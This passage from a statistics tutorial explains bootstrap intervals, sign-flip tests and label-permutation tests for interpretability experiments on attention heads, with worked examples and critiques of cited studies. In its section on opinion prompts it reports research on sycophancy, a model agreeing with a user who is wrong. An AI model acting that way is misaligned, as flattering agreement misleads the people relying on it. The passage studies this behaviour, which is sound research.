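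The interval reaches 0.20 above the estimate but only 0.11 below it. This is common for ratios, because a small denominator inflates the ratio more than a large one shrinks it. A symmetric interval doesn't reflect this, and it can also lead to contradictory conclusions on different scales. In Hesterberg's data on blood pressure, the group with high blood pressure had about 2.1 times the risk of heart disease. A symmetric interval for the ratio ran from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no difference). Computing a symmetric interval for the logarithm of the ratio and converting it back gave 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. The percentile interval was 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale. The BCa interval also doesn't depend on the scale, so either is a better choice for ratios than a symmetric interval.

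None of these intervals is reliable if the average gap comes close to zero in some resamples.

### Comparing chosen heads with control heads

Researchers often want to know whether their chosen heads have a larger effect than a fixed set of control heads. Printing two intervals and checking whether they overlap does not answer this. Suppose the chosen heads have a mean effect of 0.60 with an interval from 0.40 to 0.80, and the controls 0.40 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. The intervals overlap, and each mean has a standard error of about 0.10. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the standard error of their difference is

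√(0.10² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.063

The difference of 0.20 then has an interval from about 0.08 to 0.32, which excludes zero.

The opposite mistake, also common, is to conclude that two effects differ because only one interval excludes zero. Suppose the chosen heads have an interval from 0.05 to 0.45 and the controls have one from −0.05 to 0.35. Only the first excludes zero, but the means differ by just 0.10, and that difference may well be due to the choice of prompts.

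The remedy is to compute the difference for each prompt pair i first:

c(i) = effect of the chosen heads on pair i − effect of the control heads on pair i

The researcher then bootstraps c(i) like any other per-pair effect. For a statistic that cannot be computed from a single prompt, such as a correlation, the researcher draws the rows once per resample and computes the statistic for both sets of heads on those rows.

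Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use this second form to test whether language models respond to a patient's gender in medical questions. Swapping the gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of 919 cases, while rephrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. Each resample draws one set of questions and computes both rates on it. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

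The paired bootstrap can also compare heads with another method. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, averaged the attention patterns of ten heads in a protein language model to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. He selected the heads on ten proteins and tested them on 29 others against an established method that mutates every position in turn. The average precision was 0.459 for the heads and 0.369 for the mutation method. A paired bootstrap of the 29 differences gave p < 0.001.

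Three other models showed the same advantage on the same 29 proteins. Thorstenson warns that these results are correlated because they come from one small sample, so they are not four independent replications. Likewise, if ten heads all have clear effects on the same 50 prompts, an unusual set of prompts could have inflated all ten effects.

### Why the share of resamples below zero is not a p-value

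A p-value requires the null distribution, which a permutation test builds by shuffling labels or flipping signs. The bootstrap distribution is centred on the observed effect instead, so the share of resamples in which the effect is zero or negative is not a p-value. Yang and colleagues report this share as a one-sided p-value for the difference between their two rates.

The shortcut is partly justified. If the bootstrap distribution is symmetric and its width does not depend on its centre, a researcher can shift it to centre on zero. The share above the observed effect after the shift then equals the share below zero before it. In a large sample, the two shares are often nearly equal.

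With eight pairs, the calculation can be badly wrong. The eight effects allow 8⁸ = 16,777,216 equally likely ordered resamples, few enough to count exactly. The mean is zero or less in 22,092 of them, a share of 0.0013. After the distribution is shifted to have mean zero, only 2,071 resamples reach the observed mean of 0.4125, a share of 0.0001. The ordinary one-sided t-test gives p = 0.011. The two bootstrap shares differ by about a factor of ten because the effects are skewed, and both are far smaller than the t-test's p-value, mainly because the bootstrap distribution is too narrow.

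Pandey's table of patching and ablation results gives paired-bootstrap p-values of exactly 0 for Mistral-7B. This kind of p-value is 0 when no resample lands on the wrong side of zero, which depends on the number of resamples, B. With 2,000 resamples, the smallest share above zero is 1/2,000 = 0.0005. The usual correction for tests that use random draws, (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of resamples on the wrong side, would give about 0.0005 instead of 0, though it does not turn a bootstrap share into a permutation p-value.

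The same table gives p < 0.0001 for patching in two larger models, but 2,000 resamples are too few to support that value. The smallest nonzero proportion they can give is 1/2,000, or 0.0005, and a count of zero doesn't establish that p is below 0.0001. That would take at least 10,000 resamples or a formula that extrapolates the tail.

A bootstrap p-value of 1.0 does not always mean "no effect". Pandey replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-3.3-70B with their averages to test whether the model needs them. The result was −20.1%, against −3.4% for random heads, with p = 1.0. If the test counts resamples at or below zero, this p-value means that practically all of them were negative, which would be strong evidence of an effect in the unexpected direction. Pandey, however, describes the result as indistinguishable from that of random heads. A confidence interval for the difference between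 the two sets would show whether they differ.

### Opinion prompts in four models

Pandey's main subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. He reports that largely the same heads respond to false statements whether the model evaluates them on their own or a user asserts them. He then asked whether these heads also affect agreement with opinions that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza."

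In each of four models, the heads that ranked near the top in all three tasks were zeroed on 200 opinion prompts not used to select them. The two outcomes were the change in the rate of agreement and the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The 95% intervals come from 2,000 paired resamples. The last column subtracts the average effect of five random sets of heads.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Change in agreement rate | Change in logit difference | Logit change minus random heads |
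|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 4 | −0.020 (−0.04 to 0.00) | +0.249 (0.18 to 0.31) | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 0.000 (0 to 0) | +0.061 (−0.01 to 0.13) | −0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | +0.035 (−0.01 to 0.08) | +0.025 (−0.05 to 0.10) | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | −0.065 (−0.10 to −0.04) | −0.167 (−0.21 to −0.12) | −0.28 |

Zeroing the heads clearly changed the logit difference in two of the four models, pushing Gemma towards agreement and Llama-3.3 away from it. Pandey therefore does not claim that the heads have one consistent role in agreement with opinions. Pooling the four models would have hidden these opposite effects, since the average logit change is only 0.04.

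Gemma's two measures also moved in opposite directions, with the average logit difference rising and the agreement rate falling. The rate was already about 0.94, so it had little room to rise, and a few prompts near the threshold can lower it even when the average logit difference goes up. The interval for the change in the rate just reaches zero, so the fall may be due to chance.

Qwen's interval is 0 to 0 because the model agreed with every prompt before and after the ablation. Every paired difference is zero, so every resample has a mean of zero. The interval's zero width doesn't mean the estimate is perfectly precise. An exact interval for 0 changes in 200 prompts extends to 1.8%, so the true rate of changed answers could be anywhere below that.

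The last column is the one that compares the selected heads with others, but it has no intervals. Its largest entry is Qwen's −0.46. Since the selected heads changed Qwen's logit difference by only +0.061, the random heads must have raised it by about 0.52 on average. The interval for the selected heads includes zero, which suggests that they had no effect in Qwen, but the comparison suggests that random heads had a much larger effect than the selected ones. Bootstrapping the per-prompt difference would show whether that gap could be due to the choice of prompts. With only five random sets, the gap could also be due to one set that happened to contain an important head, and resampling prompts cannot rule that out.

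## Testing against zero by flipping signs

The sign-shuffle test uses the same per-pair effects as the bootstrap but builds a null distribution, which the bootstrap does not. It repeatedly gives each effect a random sign while keeping its size, and counts how often the new mean is at least as large as the observed one.

The null hypothesis is that the per-pair effects are independent and symmetric about zero, so an effect of +0.4, for example, is as likely as one of −0.4. Under this hypothesis, every pattern of signs is as likely as the observed one.

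Symmetry about zero implies a mean of zero, but a mean of zero does not imply symmetry. If removing a head slightly improves the answer on most prompts and makes it much worse on a few, the mean effect can be zero even though the effects are far from symmetric.

### Where the symmetry comes from

The design can guarantee symmetry when each effect is a difference between two prompt conditions. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) describes the matched-pair experiment, in which a researcher pairs similar units and tosses a coin to decide which unit in each pair gets the treatment. If the treatment does nothing, the two labels in a pair are exchangeable, so the differences are symmetric about zero and the test is valid at any sample size.

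Prompt experiments can copy this design. To test whether a head matters more when a user endorses a statement, a researcher can pair similar statements and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the endorsement. The researcher can't do the same with truth, because a coin toss can't decide which statement is true. In *Excess Separability*, a study of whether models have seen test questions during training, Braun (2026) points out that only randomisation makes two sets of items exactly exchangeable, while matching them by hand does so approximately at best.

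An ablation experiment runs every prompt through both the intact model and the ablated one, so there is no random assignment to conditions. A nonzero effect on even one prompt disproves the hypothesis that removing the head changes nothing, so the researcher instead tests whether removal helps and harms equally often and by equal amounts. The design gives no reason to expect this symmetry, even from a head with no role in the task, so the researcher has to assume it.

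Whether the assumption holds also depends on the metric. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model starts with a logit difference of zero on every prompt. If removing a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the effects are symmetric about zero and the null hypothesis is true for logit difference. But the same changes raise the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.57 nats on the first half and lower it by 1.43 nats on the rest. Log-probability therefore falls by 0.43 nats on average, and the null hypothesis is false for that metric.

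### Counting the sign patterns

1. Take one effect per resampling unit and compute the mean.
2. Give each effect a plus or a minus sign, each with probability 1/2, and recompute the mean.
3. Go through all 2ⁿ sign patterns or, if there are too many, draw B of them at random.
4. With all patterns, the one-sided p-value is the share whose mean is at least as large as the observed one. For a two-sided test, compare absolute values.

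With 20 units there are 1,048,576 sign patterns, which a computer can check quickly. With 40 there are about 1.1 trillion, so the test uses a random sample of them instead.

The eight effects from the bootstrap example (0.9, 0.4, 0.7, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and −0.2) allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Their sum is 3.3, and ranking patterns by sum is the same as ranking them by mean. If all eight were positive, the sum would be 3.9, and each minus sign lowers it by twice the size of the effect. A pattern therefore reaches 3.3 only if the sizes of its negative effects add up to 0.3 or less:

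| Sizes with a minus sign | Sum |
|---|---|
| none | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 (the real data) | 3.3 |

Five patterns qualify, so the one-sided p-value is 5/256 = 0.020. Five others reach −3.3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256 = 0.039.

The test also distinguishes heads A and C, which have the same mean effect in the first invented table. All of head A's effects are positive, so only the observed sign pattern reaches the observed sum, and p = 1/256 = 0.004. For head C, 40 of the 256 patterns reach the observed sum because its one large effect has a plus sign in half of all patterns, so p = 0.16.

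The fourth and fifth rows of the table are tied, but a program can compute different sums for them because computers store 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as binary approximations. Adding the eight numbers from left to right in standard double precision gives 3.2999999999999998 for the real data and 3.3000000000000007 for the tied pattern. The program still counts the tie because rounding happened to make the tied pattern's sum the larger one. If the tied pattern had been the real data, the program would have counted four patterns instead of five and reported p = 0.016. Counting every sum that is at least the observed sum minus a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁹, prevents this error. The tolerance must be larger than the rounding error but much smaller than any difference that matters.

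### Flipping whole units

Rows that share a template or a fact are not independent, so the test has to flip their signs together. In the grouped version of the example, the eight effects came from four templates, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns. Two of them give a sum at least as large as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value rises from 0.020 to 2/16 = 0.125. With four independent units, the one-sided p-value can never be below 1/16 = 0.0625, however large the effects are. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six units, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32 = 0.0625.

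Machine-learning studies often misuse sign flipping when they compare two models by cross-validation, which trains and tests the models on several overlapping splits of one dataset. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes studies that flip the sign of each split's performance difference separately. Because these differences are dependent, the test produces too many false positives.

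Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that random draws from a set of transformations give a valid test if the full set is a group. This means that the set includes the transformation that changes nothing, that combining any two members gives another member, and that each member has another that undoes it, or undoes itself. The set of all 2ⁿ sign patterns is a group, and so is the set of patterns that flip whole templates.

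Flipping exactly half of the effects each time can make p-values too small, because these patterns are not a group (two half-flips in a row need not flip half). With the eight effects there are 70 such patterns, and none reaches 3.3. Adding the real data to the count gives a p-value of 1/71 = 0.014. But when all eight effects get random signs, a p-value this low comes up in 8 of the 256 patterns, or 3.1% of the time, so the test would raise a false alarm more than twice as often as its p-value implies.

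### Why the formula adds one

When a researcher draws B random sign patterns and k of them match or exceed the observed statistic, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

The real data are themselves one of the possible sign patterns. Under the null hypothesis and without ties, the observed statistic is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among itself and the B random ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that k, the number of random statistics at least as extreme as the observed one, then takes each value from 0 to B with probability 1/(B + 1). The p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer, which is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

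The more obvious formula, k/B, is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from all possible sign flips, but a test that uses it rejects too often. With B = 20 and a 5% threshold, the test rejects when k is 0 or 1, which happens in 2/21 = 9.5% of experiments with no effect. With B = 1,000, the error rate is 5.1%, which seems harmless.

The uncorrected formula is a problem when a researcher runs many tests with a strict threshold. With 1,000 random sign patterns, it gives p = 0 in about one of every 1,001 tests where there is no effect, and zero passes any threshold. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get p = 0 even if none had an effect. In a language model with 5,000 heads, about five heads would get p = 0 under the same conditions. The corrected formula can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so a researcher who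 needs smaller p-values has to draw more patterns.

A full count needs no correction because it already includes the real data, so the p-value of the eight effects is 5/256 rather than 6/257. When random draws can repeat a pattern, including the original one, the corrected formula slightly overestimates the p-value. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 252 possible arrangements and 100 draws, none of which reaches the observed value. The exact p-value is 0.0080, and the formula gives 0.0099. The difference is negligible when the number of possible patterns is much larger than B.

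### From the test to an interval

The same procedure can test any other value for a head's effect. To test 0.05, the researcher subtracts 0.05 from all eight effects and flips the signs of the results. Seven of the 256 patterns then reach the observed sum, so the one-sided p-value is 7/256 = 0.027. For 0.04, six patterns reach it, and p = 0.023. The values that neither one-sided test rejects at the 2.5% level form a 95% confidence interval, whose lower end here is 0.05.

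There is a shortcut that avoids testing candidates one by one. Flipping the signs of some subset of the effects, after subtracting a candidate value μ, changes the sum by

−2 × (number of effects in the subset) × (subset mean − μ)

The flipped sum is therefore at least as large as the observed sum exactly when the subset's mean is at most μ. For any candidate μ, the number of such patterns is the number of subset means at or below μ, plus one for the pattern that flips nothing.

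Eight effects have 255 non-empty subsets. The six lowest subset means are −0.20, −0.15, −0.10, 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and the six highest are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75. A test at the 2.5% level rejects when six or fewer sign patterns qualify, because 6/256 = 0.023 and 7/256 = 0.027. The interval therefore runs from the sixth-lowest subset mean to the sixth-highest, which is 0.05 to 0.75.

Hartigan (1969) introduced the term "typical values" for such numbers. If the effects come from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its centre, the 255 means divide the number line into 256 stretches, and the centre is equally likely to fall in each. The interval leaves out six stretches at each end, so it covers the centre with probability 244/256 = 95.3%. Ties make these probabilities unequal, but including the endpoints keeps the coverage at 95.3% or more.

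With more units, a random sample of subsets can replace the full list. For 9,999 random non-empty subsets, the interval runs from the 250th-lowest mean to the 250th-highest. *Sets of typical subsamples* (Atkins and Sherman, 1992) gives a group condition under which a smaller fixed collection of subsets has Hartigan's property.

Researchers who test candidate values directly should draw the flips once and reuse them. Glazer and Stark (2024), in *Fast Conservative Monte Carlo Confidence Sets*, explain that the interval remains valid because its coverage depends only on the test of the true value. Drawing new flips for every candidate makes the p-value jump at random, which can prevent a search for the endpoints from converging. *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models* (2026) also uses one set of flips for all candidates when it inverts sign-flip tests in regression models.

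A standard root-finding routine can fail even with shared flips. Glazer and Stark point out that the p-value changes in steps as the candidate moves, so it may never equal 0.025, or may equal it over a whole range. If it equals 0.025 over a range, the routine can stop at the wrong end and return an interval that is too short.

For the eight effects, the bootstrap's percentile interval was 0.15 to 0.66, and the ordinary t interval was 0.08 to 0.75. The interval from sign flips, 0.05 to 0.75, is close to the t interval although it does not assume a normal distribution. It is wider than the percentile interval mainly because sign flips measure spread around the candidate value, while the bootstrap measures it around the sample mean. With a candidate of zero, the standard deviation of the flipped means is

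√(Σdᵢ²)/n = 0.197

while the bootstrap standard error is 0.133. In a large sample with a true mean of zero, the sample mean is close to zero and the two measures agree.

The bootstrap works better when there are many pairs and the effects are skewed. Babu notes in *Subsample and Half-Sample Methods* that the bootstrap corrects for skewness in the distribution of a mean, whereas estimates from Hartigan's subsamples have zero skewness regardless of the population's distribution.

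### What skewed effects do to the test

Suppose a head's effect is −0.1 on nine prompts in ten and +0.9 on the tenth, so its mean effect is zero. A sample of eight prompts misses the rare large effect 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and all eight effects are then −0.1. Only two of the 256 sign patterns give a mean as far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 0.008. A researcher testing at the 5% level would reject a mean of zero in 43% of experiments, even though it is the true mean.

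Each rejection is correct in that this head's effects are asymmetric, but a researcher who concludes that the mean differs from zero is wrong. With 50 pairs the rejection rate falls to about 11%, still more than twice the nominal 5%. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that for independent effects with finite variance, the rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, even without symmetry. Skew is therefore a small-sample problem, but 50 pairs can be too few when a handful of prompts account for most of the effect.

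A plot of the effects is the best first check. If a head has an effect, its values won't be symmetric about zero, so the researcher should look for symmetry around the median instead. The eight effects have a median of 0.45, with the largest 0.45 above it and the smallest 0.65 below, which is a mild left skew. Eight values are too few to rule out rare extreme effects, so the researcher should also consider whether the metric or the task is likely to produce them. Log-probability often does, because once the model is fairly sure of the right answer, it can fall much further than it can rise.

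If the plot shows strong skew and there are enough pairs, bootstrap-t is better for a claim about the mean. For a claim about the typical prompt, an interval for the median doesn't require symmetry. *AICO* (2025), a method for testing whether an input feature matters to a trained model, computes its interval for the median effect directly from the ordered values. With eight values, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest contains the population median with probability 1 − 18/256 = 93%. For the eight effects, that range is −0.1 to 0.8, which includes zero. Because this procedure ignores the distances between effects, it gives weaker evidence against zero here than the sign-shuffle test.

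### Dividing by the standard error

Statisticians often make shuffling tests more robust by studentising the statistic, that is, by dividing the mean by its own standard error and recomputing both after every shuffle. For one head and sign flips, this changes nothing. Flipping signs leaves the squared effects as they were, so their average Q stays fixed. The studentised mean is

t = m / √((Q − m²)/(n − 1))

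where m is the mean after the flip. With Q fixed, t rises whenever m rises, so the patterns keep their order. Five of 256 patterns still reach the observed value, and the p-value stays at 0.020. Studentising therefore does not repair a skewed sign-flip test. It becomes useful when a researcher compares several heads whose effects vary by different amounts, because it puts them on a common scale.

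It also matters when the two conditions are not paired. Suppose a researcher has effects for 20 true statements with a standard deviation of 2.0 and for 80 unrelated false statements with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both groups have the same population mean, the difference between their sample means has a standard error of

√(2.0²/20 + 0.5²/80) = 0.45

Shuffling the labels mixes the two groups into one with a variance of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.0, so the shuffled differences have a standard error of only √(1/20 + 1/80) = 0.25. By the normal approximation, a test at the 5% level would then reject about 28% of the time even though the means are equal.

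A studentised test divides each difference by √(s₁²/20 + s₂²/80), recomputing both standard deviations after each shuffle. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this restores the correct error rate in large samples and keeps the test exact if the two distributions are identical. They checked it on samples of 100 earnings records from two populations adjusted to have equal means. The test based on the plain difference in means rejected too often, while the studentised test rejected at close to the nominal rate. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) finds the same fault in tests that compare medians and applies the same remedy.

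For means, the fault also disappears in large samples if the groups are the same size, which is a reason to collect equal numbers of true and false statements even when they don't form pairs.

### Why almost every active head differs from zero

Suppose a head has a true mean effect of 0.02 logits, and its per-pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error is 0.05, so the expected mean is only 0.4 standard errors from zero. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.005, so the expected mean is 4 standard errors from zero and the two-sided p-value is typically around 0.00006, even though the head's true effect is no larger.

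An active head adds to the residual stream and later layers respond to it, and there is no reason for the effects to cancel exactly over all prompts. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who wrote that the effects of two treatments "are always different—in some decimal place". Tukey advised asking first whether the direction of the difference can be determined from the data. For a head, that means reporting whether it supports or opposes the right answer, along with an interval for the size of the effect.

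In Huang's copying task, zeroing a randomly chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.029 nats on average, against 0.412 for the selected heads. The interval around 0.412 implies a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.31 nats. If the random heads' effects varied as much from prompt to prompt, about 440 prompts would put an average of 0.029 two standard errors above zero. With 500 such prompts, a researcher could therefore reject the null hypothesis of zero effect for a set of heads with only a fourteenth of the selected heads' effect.

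## Shuffling the prompt labels and rerunning the analysis

Flipping signs works when each prompt pair gives one signed number and the statistic is the mean of those numbers. Many analyses instead produce the length of a vector, a ranking, or a set of heads found by a search. A label-permutation test also handles these cases. The researcher keeps the prompts, randomly reassigns their condition labels ("true" and "false", for example), and reruns the whole analysis, from the labels to the final statistic. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution, and the p-value formula is the same as for sign flips.

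### Shuffling within pairs and across pairs

Suppose a researcher removes a head and records the damage on the true and the false version of five facts. These numbers are invented:

| Fact | Damage on true version | Damage on false version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Swapping the two labels within a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, so for a mean difference this test is the same as the sign-shuffle test. Of the 32 possible assignments, only the real one gives a mean difference of 0.1 or more, so p = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

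Shuffling all ten labels together gives a very different p-value of 0.42, because 105 of the 252 ways to label five of the ten rows "true" give a mean difference of at least 0.1. The head matters about five times as much for fact 5 as for fact 1, so labeling both versions of fact 5 "true" can easily produce a larger difference than the correct labels do.

Shuffling across pairs also tests a different hypothesis, that all ten rows are exchangeable. This treats a true statement about fact 1 as interchangeable with a false one about fact 5, an assumption that a study of truth doesn't need. It also removes the correlation between the two versions of a fact. If that correlation is 0.95, the null distribution is about 4.5 times too wide, as in the unpaired bootstrap. If it is negative, the null distribution is too narrow and the test produces too many false positives. Shuffling labels across all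 prompts makes sense only when the prompts are unpaired.

### Scores that cannot be negative

Pandey ranks heads by how much their outputs differ between two conditions. For each head, he averages the output over 200 prompts per condition, subtracts one average from the other, multiplies the difference by the output matrix, and takes the length (norm) of the resulting vector. This score needs no ablation, so computing it for all 5,120 heads of a large model takes little compute. But because a length cannot be negative, sampling noise makes the score larger than zero even for a head whose average output is truly the same in both conditions.

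The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. Let xᵢ be the head's output on the true statement of pair i minus its output on the false one, x̄ the average of these vectors over n independent pairs, and δ their average over the whole population. The expected square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance. Coordinate k of x̄ has mean δₖ and variance σₖ²/n, so

E[x̄ₖ²] = δₖ² + σₖ²/n

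Adding up the coordinates gives

E‖x̄‖² = ‖δ‖² + (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/n

The expected squared score is the true squared length plus the total variance divided by n. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 coordinates. If each has variance 1 and n = 100, the second term is 64/100 = 0.64, so a head with no effect at all scores about √0.64 = 0.8. The formula gives these typical scores:

| True length | Typical score, 100 pairs | Typical score, 400 pairs |
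|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 2.04 |

Bootstrapping inflates the score further, because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in x̄. For a head with no effect and a score of 0.8, the squared length averages about 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 over resamples, and the percentile interval for the length runs from about 0.95 to 1.30. That interval excludes both the true value of zero and the observed score. Because almost no resample has a length of exactly zero, the interval excludes zero for every head, so excluding zero is not evidence of an effect.

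Shuffling labels solves the problem because the shuffled scores contain the same noise as the original score. Swapping the labels of pair i turns the vector xᵢ into −xᵢ. Random signs nearly cancel the true difference δ but barely change the total variance, so the shuffled scores of the no-effect head also centre on 0.8. If the coordinates are independent and normal, 95% of that head's shuffled scores lie between 0.66 and 0.94. A head whose true difference has length 0.5 typically scores 0.94, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

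The p-value does not correct the score itself, but the researcher can get an unbiased estimate of ‖δ‖² by averaging the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ over every two different pairs. The noise in two independent pairs is unrelated, so it cancels on average. For a head with no effect, the estimate will sometimes be negative because its average must be zero.

The bias also affects comparisons between rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey found that 13 of the 15 top heads for sycophancy were also among the top 15 for false statements, when chance would give about one. A head with a highly variable output gets a high score on both tasks even if it responds to neither, so some overlap would remain after shuffling the labels. Repeatedly shuffling the labels in both tasks, ranking the heads again and counting the overlap would give the matching null distribution. Pandey's test instead permutes the identities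 of heads within each layer, which removes the overlap due to noise along with the overlap due to heads that respond to both tasks.

His other results suggest that noise is not the main explanation. Unrelated contrasts, such as sentiment and topic, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness. When he ranked Gemma's heads by activation patching, which doesn't use the norm, 10 of the top 15 still matched.

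### Repeating every step that used the labels

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads distinguishes true from false statements, and a researcher tests the one with the largest difference. If the heads are independent, that head has a one-sided p-value below 0.005 about half the time. Shuffling the labels for that head alone reproduces this misleading p-value, because it leaves out the selection step. The researcher can correct for this by ranking all the heads again after every shuffle and comparing the observed largest difference with the largest difference from each shuffle.

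Every other choice that depended on the labels also has to be repeated after each shuffle: the shortlist, the number of heads, the layer, the sign given to an effect, and any average output used for patching. Calculations that ignore the labels, such as the standard deviation over all prompts together, give the same result after every shuffle, so they don't need to be repeated. A researcher who selects heads on one set of prompts and tests them on another can instead keep the heads fixed and shuffle only the test labels.

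Li and colleagues reran their whole search for heads in Pythia-410M. Their matched pairs consist of a high-count string (150 Bs and 50 Cs) and a low-count string (50 Bs and 150 Cs), and the quantity to explain is the shift Δ in the model's preference between two answer words. Each of their 99 trials went as follows:

1. Swap the labels "high" and "low" in each distinct pair with probability 1/2. Duplicate rows swap together, while the prompts for selection, for evaluation and for computing replacement outputs get separate swaps.
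2. Score all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes between the two counts, and keep the top 192.
3. Intervene on these heads one at a time and keep 48.
4. Build a set of up to 12 heads, each time adding the head that most improves a combined ablation and patching score, with the same stopping rule as in the real search.
5. Recompute the average outputs for patching and evaluate the set on the evaluation prompts.

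The test statistic combines ablation and patching, with equal weights in the main setup:

T = ½(|Δ| − |Δ after ablation|) + ½(|Δ| − |part of Δ that patching fails to reproduce|)

The last term is an average over both patching directions. A set of heads with no effect scores 0, and one that fully accounts for the shift scores |Δ|. Li and colleagues keep T in logits because shuffling the labels often brings Δ too close to zero to divide by.

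The real search gave T = 2.69, and none of the 99 trials reached it, so p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 trials can give. Running more trials would take a lot of compute, because swapping the labels changes the outputs to be patched in and the model has to run again. Pandey's label permutations take less compute, so it is practical to run 10,000 of them.

Li and colleagues report a 95% interval of 2.55 to 2.80 around T, which they computed by resampling prompt pairs with the selected heads held fixed. They also report an interval of 0 to 0.037 for the probability that a shuffled trial reaches 2.69. None of the 99 shuffled trials did, so the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/99) = 0.037.

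The p-value is weaker evidence about the selected heads than it appears, because T can never exceed |Δ| and swapping about half the pairs cancels most of Δ. In a separate run at lower numerical precision, Δ was 3.18 for this type of string. If each of 96 evaluation pairs contributes about 3.2, the shuffled shift has a standard deviation of only 3.2/√96 ≈ 0.33. A shuffled T of 2.69 would then require a shift eight standard deviations from zero, whichever heads the search picked. Even a much weaker set of heads, with T = 1, would very probably have scored higher than all 99 shuffled trials.

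The result therefore confirms that the model responds to the letter counts and that the heads account for some of this response. It does not show that they account for more of it than other heads would. Li and colleagues say that rejecting this null hypothesis does not establish that the mechanism is unique.

Li and colleagues could run the test for only one of their four letter arrangements, the one that shuffles the letters. Each of the other three provides only one distinct pair, which allows two labellings. They require at least eight distinct pairs, which allow 256 labellings, for both selection and evaluation. They therefore record these three arrangements as not testable rather than as non-significant.

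### Shuffled labels or a random direction

Some studies remove a direction from the residual stream instead of a whole head. For a vector v of length 1, this replaces the stream h with h − (h·v)v, which deletes the part of h along v. If the output changes, the researcher needs to know whether removing any other direction would have changed it as much. There are two common ways to construct a direction for this comparison.

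*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) compares them in models that explain their own answers. Each question comes with a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The direction to test comes from how the model's internal state differs when this sentence names one wrong option rather than another. If removing the direction changes the explanation, the model may be using the expert's opinion when it explains itself.

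A shuffled-label direction is fitted by the same procedure after the options in each training question are randomly relabelled. It shows how large an effect the procedure produces when the labels carry no information. Eftekharizadeh draws a covariance-matched direction at random, without any fitting, from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's states, so it tends to point where those states vary most. This gives a baseline for the effect of a typical direction.

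In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction predicted about 95% of the variance in the named option on held-out questions. Removing it shifted the model's next-token probabilities 0.28% as much as changing the expert's opinion did (95% interval 0.22% to 0.35%). This was clearly more than the shift from removing the covariance-matched direction in all three random repetitions. However, removing the shuffled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to require strong evidence that this share was below half, so the result failed the test.

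The discrepancy probably arises because the shuffled-label direction still combines real differences caused by changing the expert's sentence. It lies among the directions that this sentence affects, even though it no longer represents a particular option. A random direction mostly reflects unrelated variation and is easier to beat. Relabelling each question separately also connects more of the options with one another than the real data do, so Eftekharizadeh describes the comparison as a stress test, not as a test that cleanly isolates the option's identity.

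The amount an intervention removes depends on how far h extends along v, so interventions can differ in size even when all directions have the same length. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a shuffled-label direction typically deleted 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as removing the fitted one, so the comparison was fair in this respect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the fitted direction passed the test in a different intervention, which replaced the part of h along v with its value under the other opinion. But using the fitted direction changed the state about three times as much as using the shuffled-label directions and twelve times as much as using the random ones, which may account for its larger effect.

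The same precautions apply to a direction inside a single head. With 64 coordinates of variance 1 and 100 pairs, shuffled labels still give a mean-difference vector of length 0.8. Scaling this vector to length 1 hides that it is noise. The researcher should therefore run the whole experiment with it and compare its final effect with that of the real direction.

### Shuffling attention weights

Another procedure with a similar name shuffles one token's attention weights, rather than prompts or labels, among the positions that token can attend to. This tests whether a head attends to certain positions more than it would if its weights were arranged randomly.

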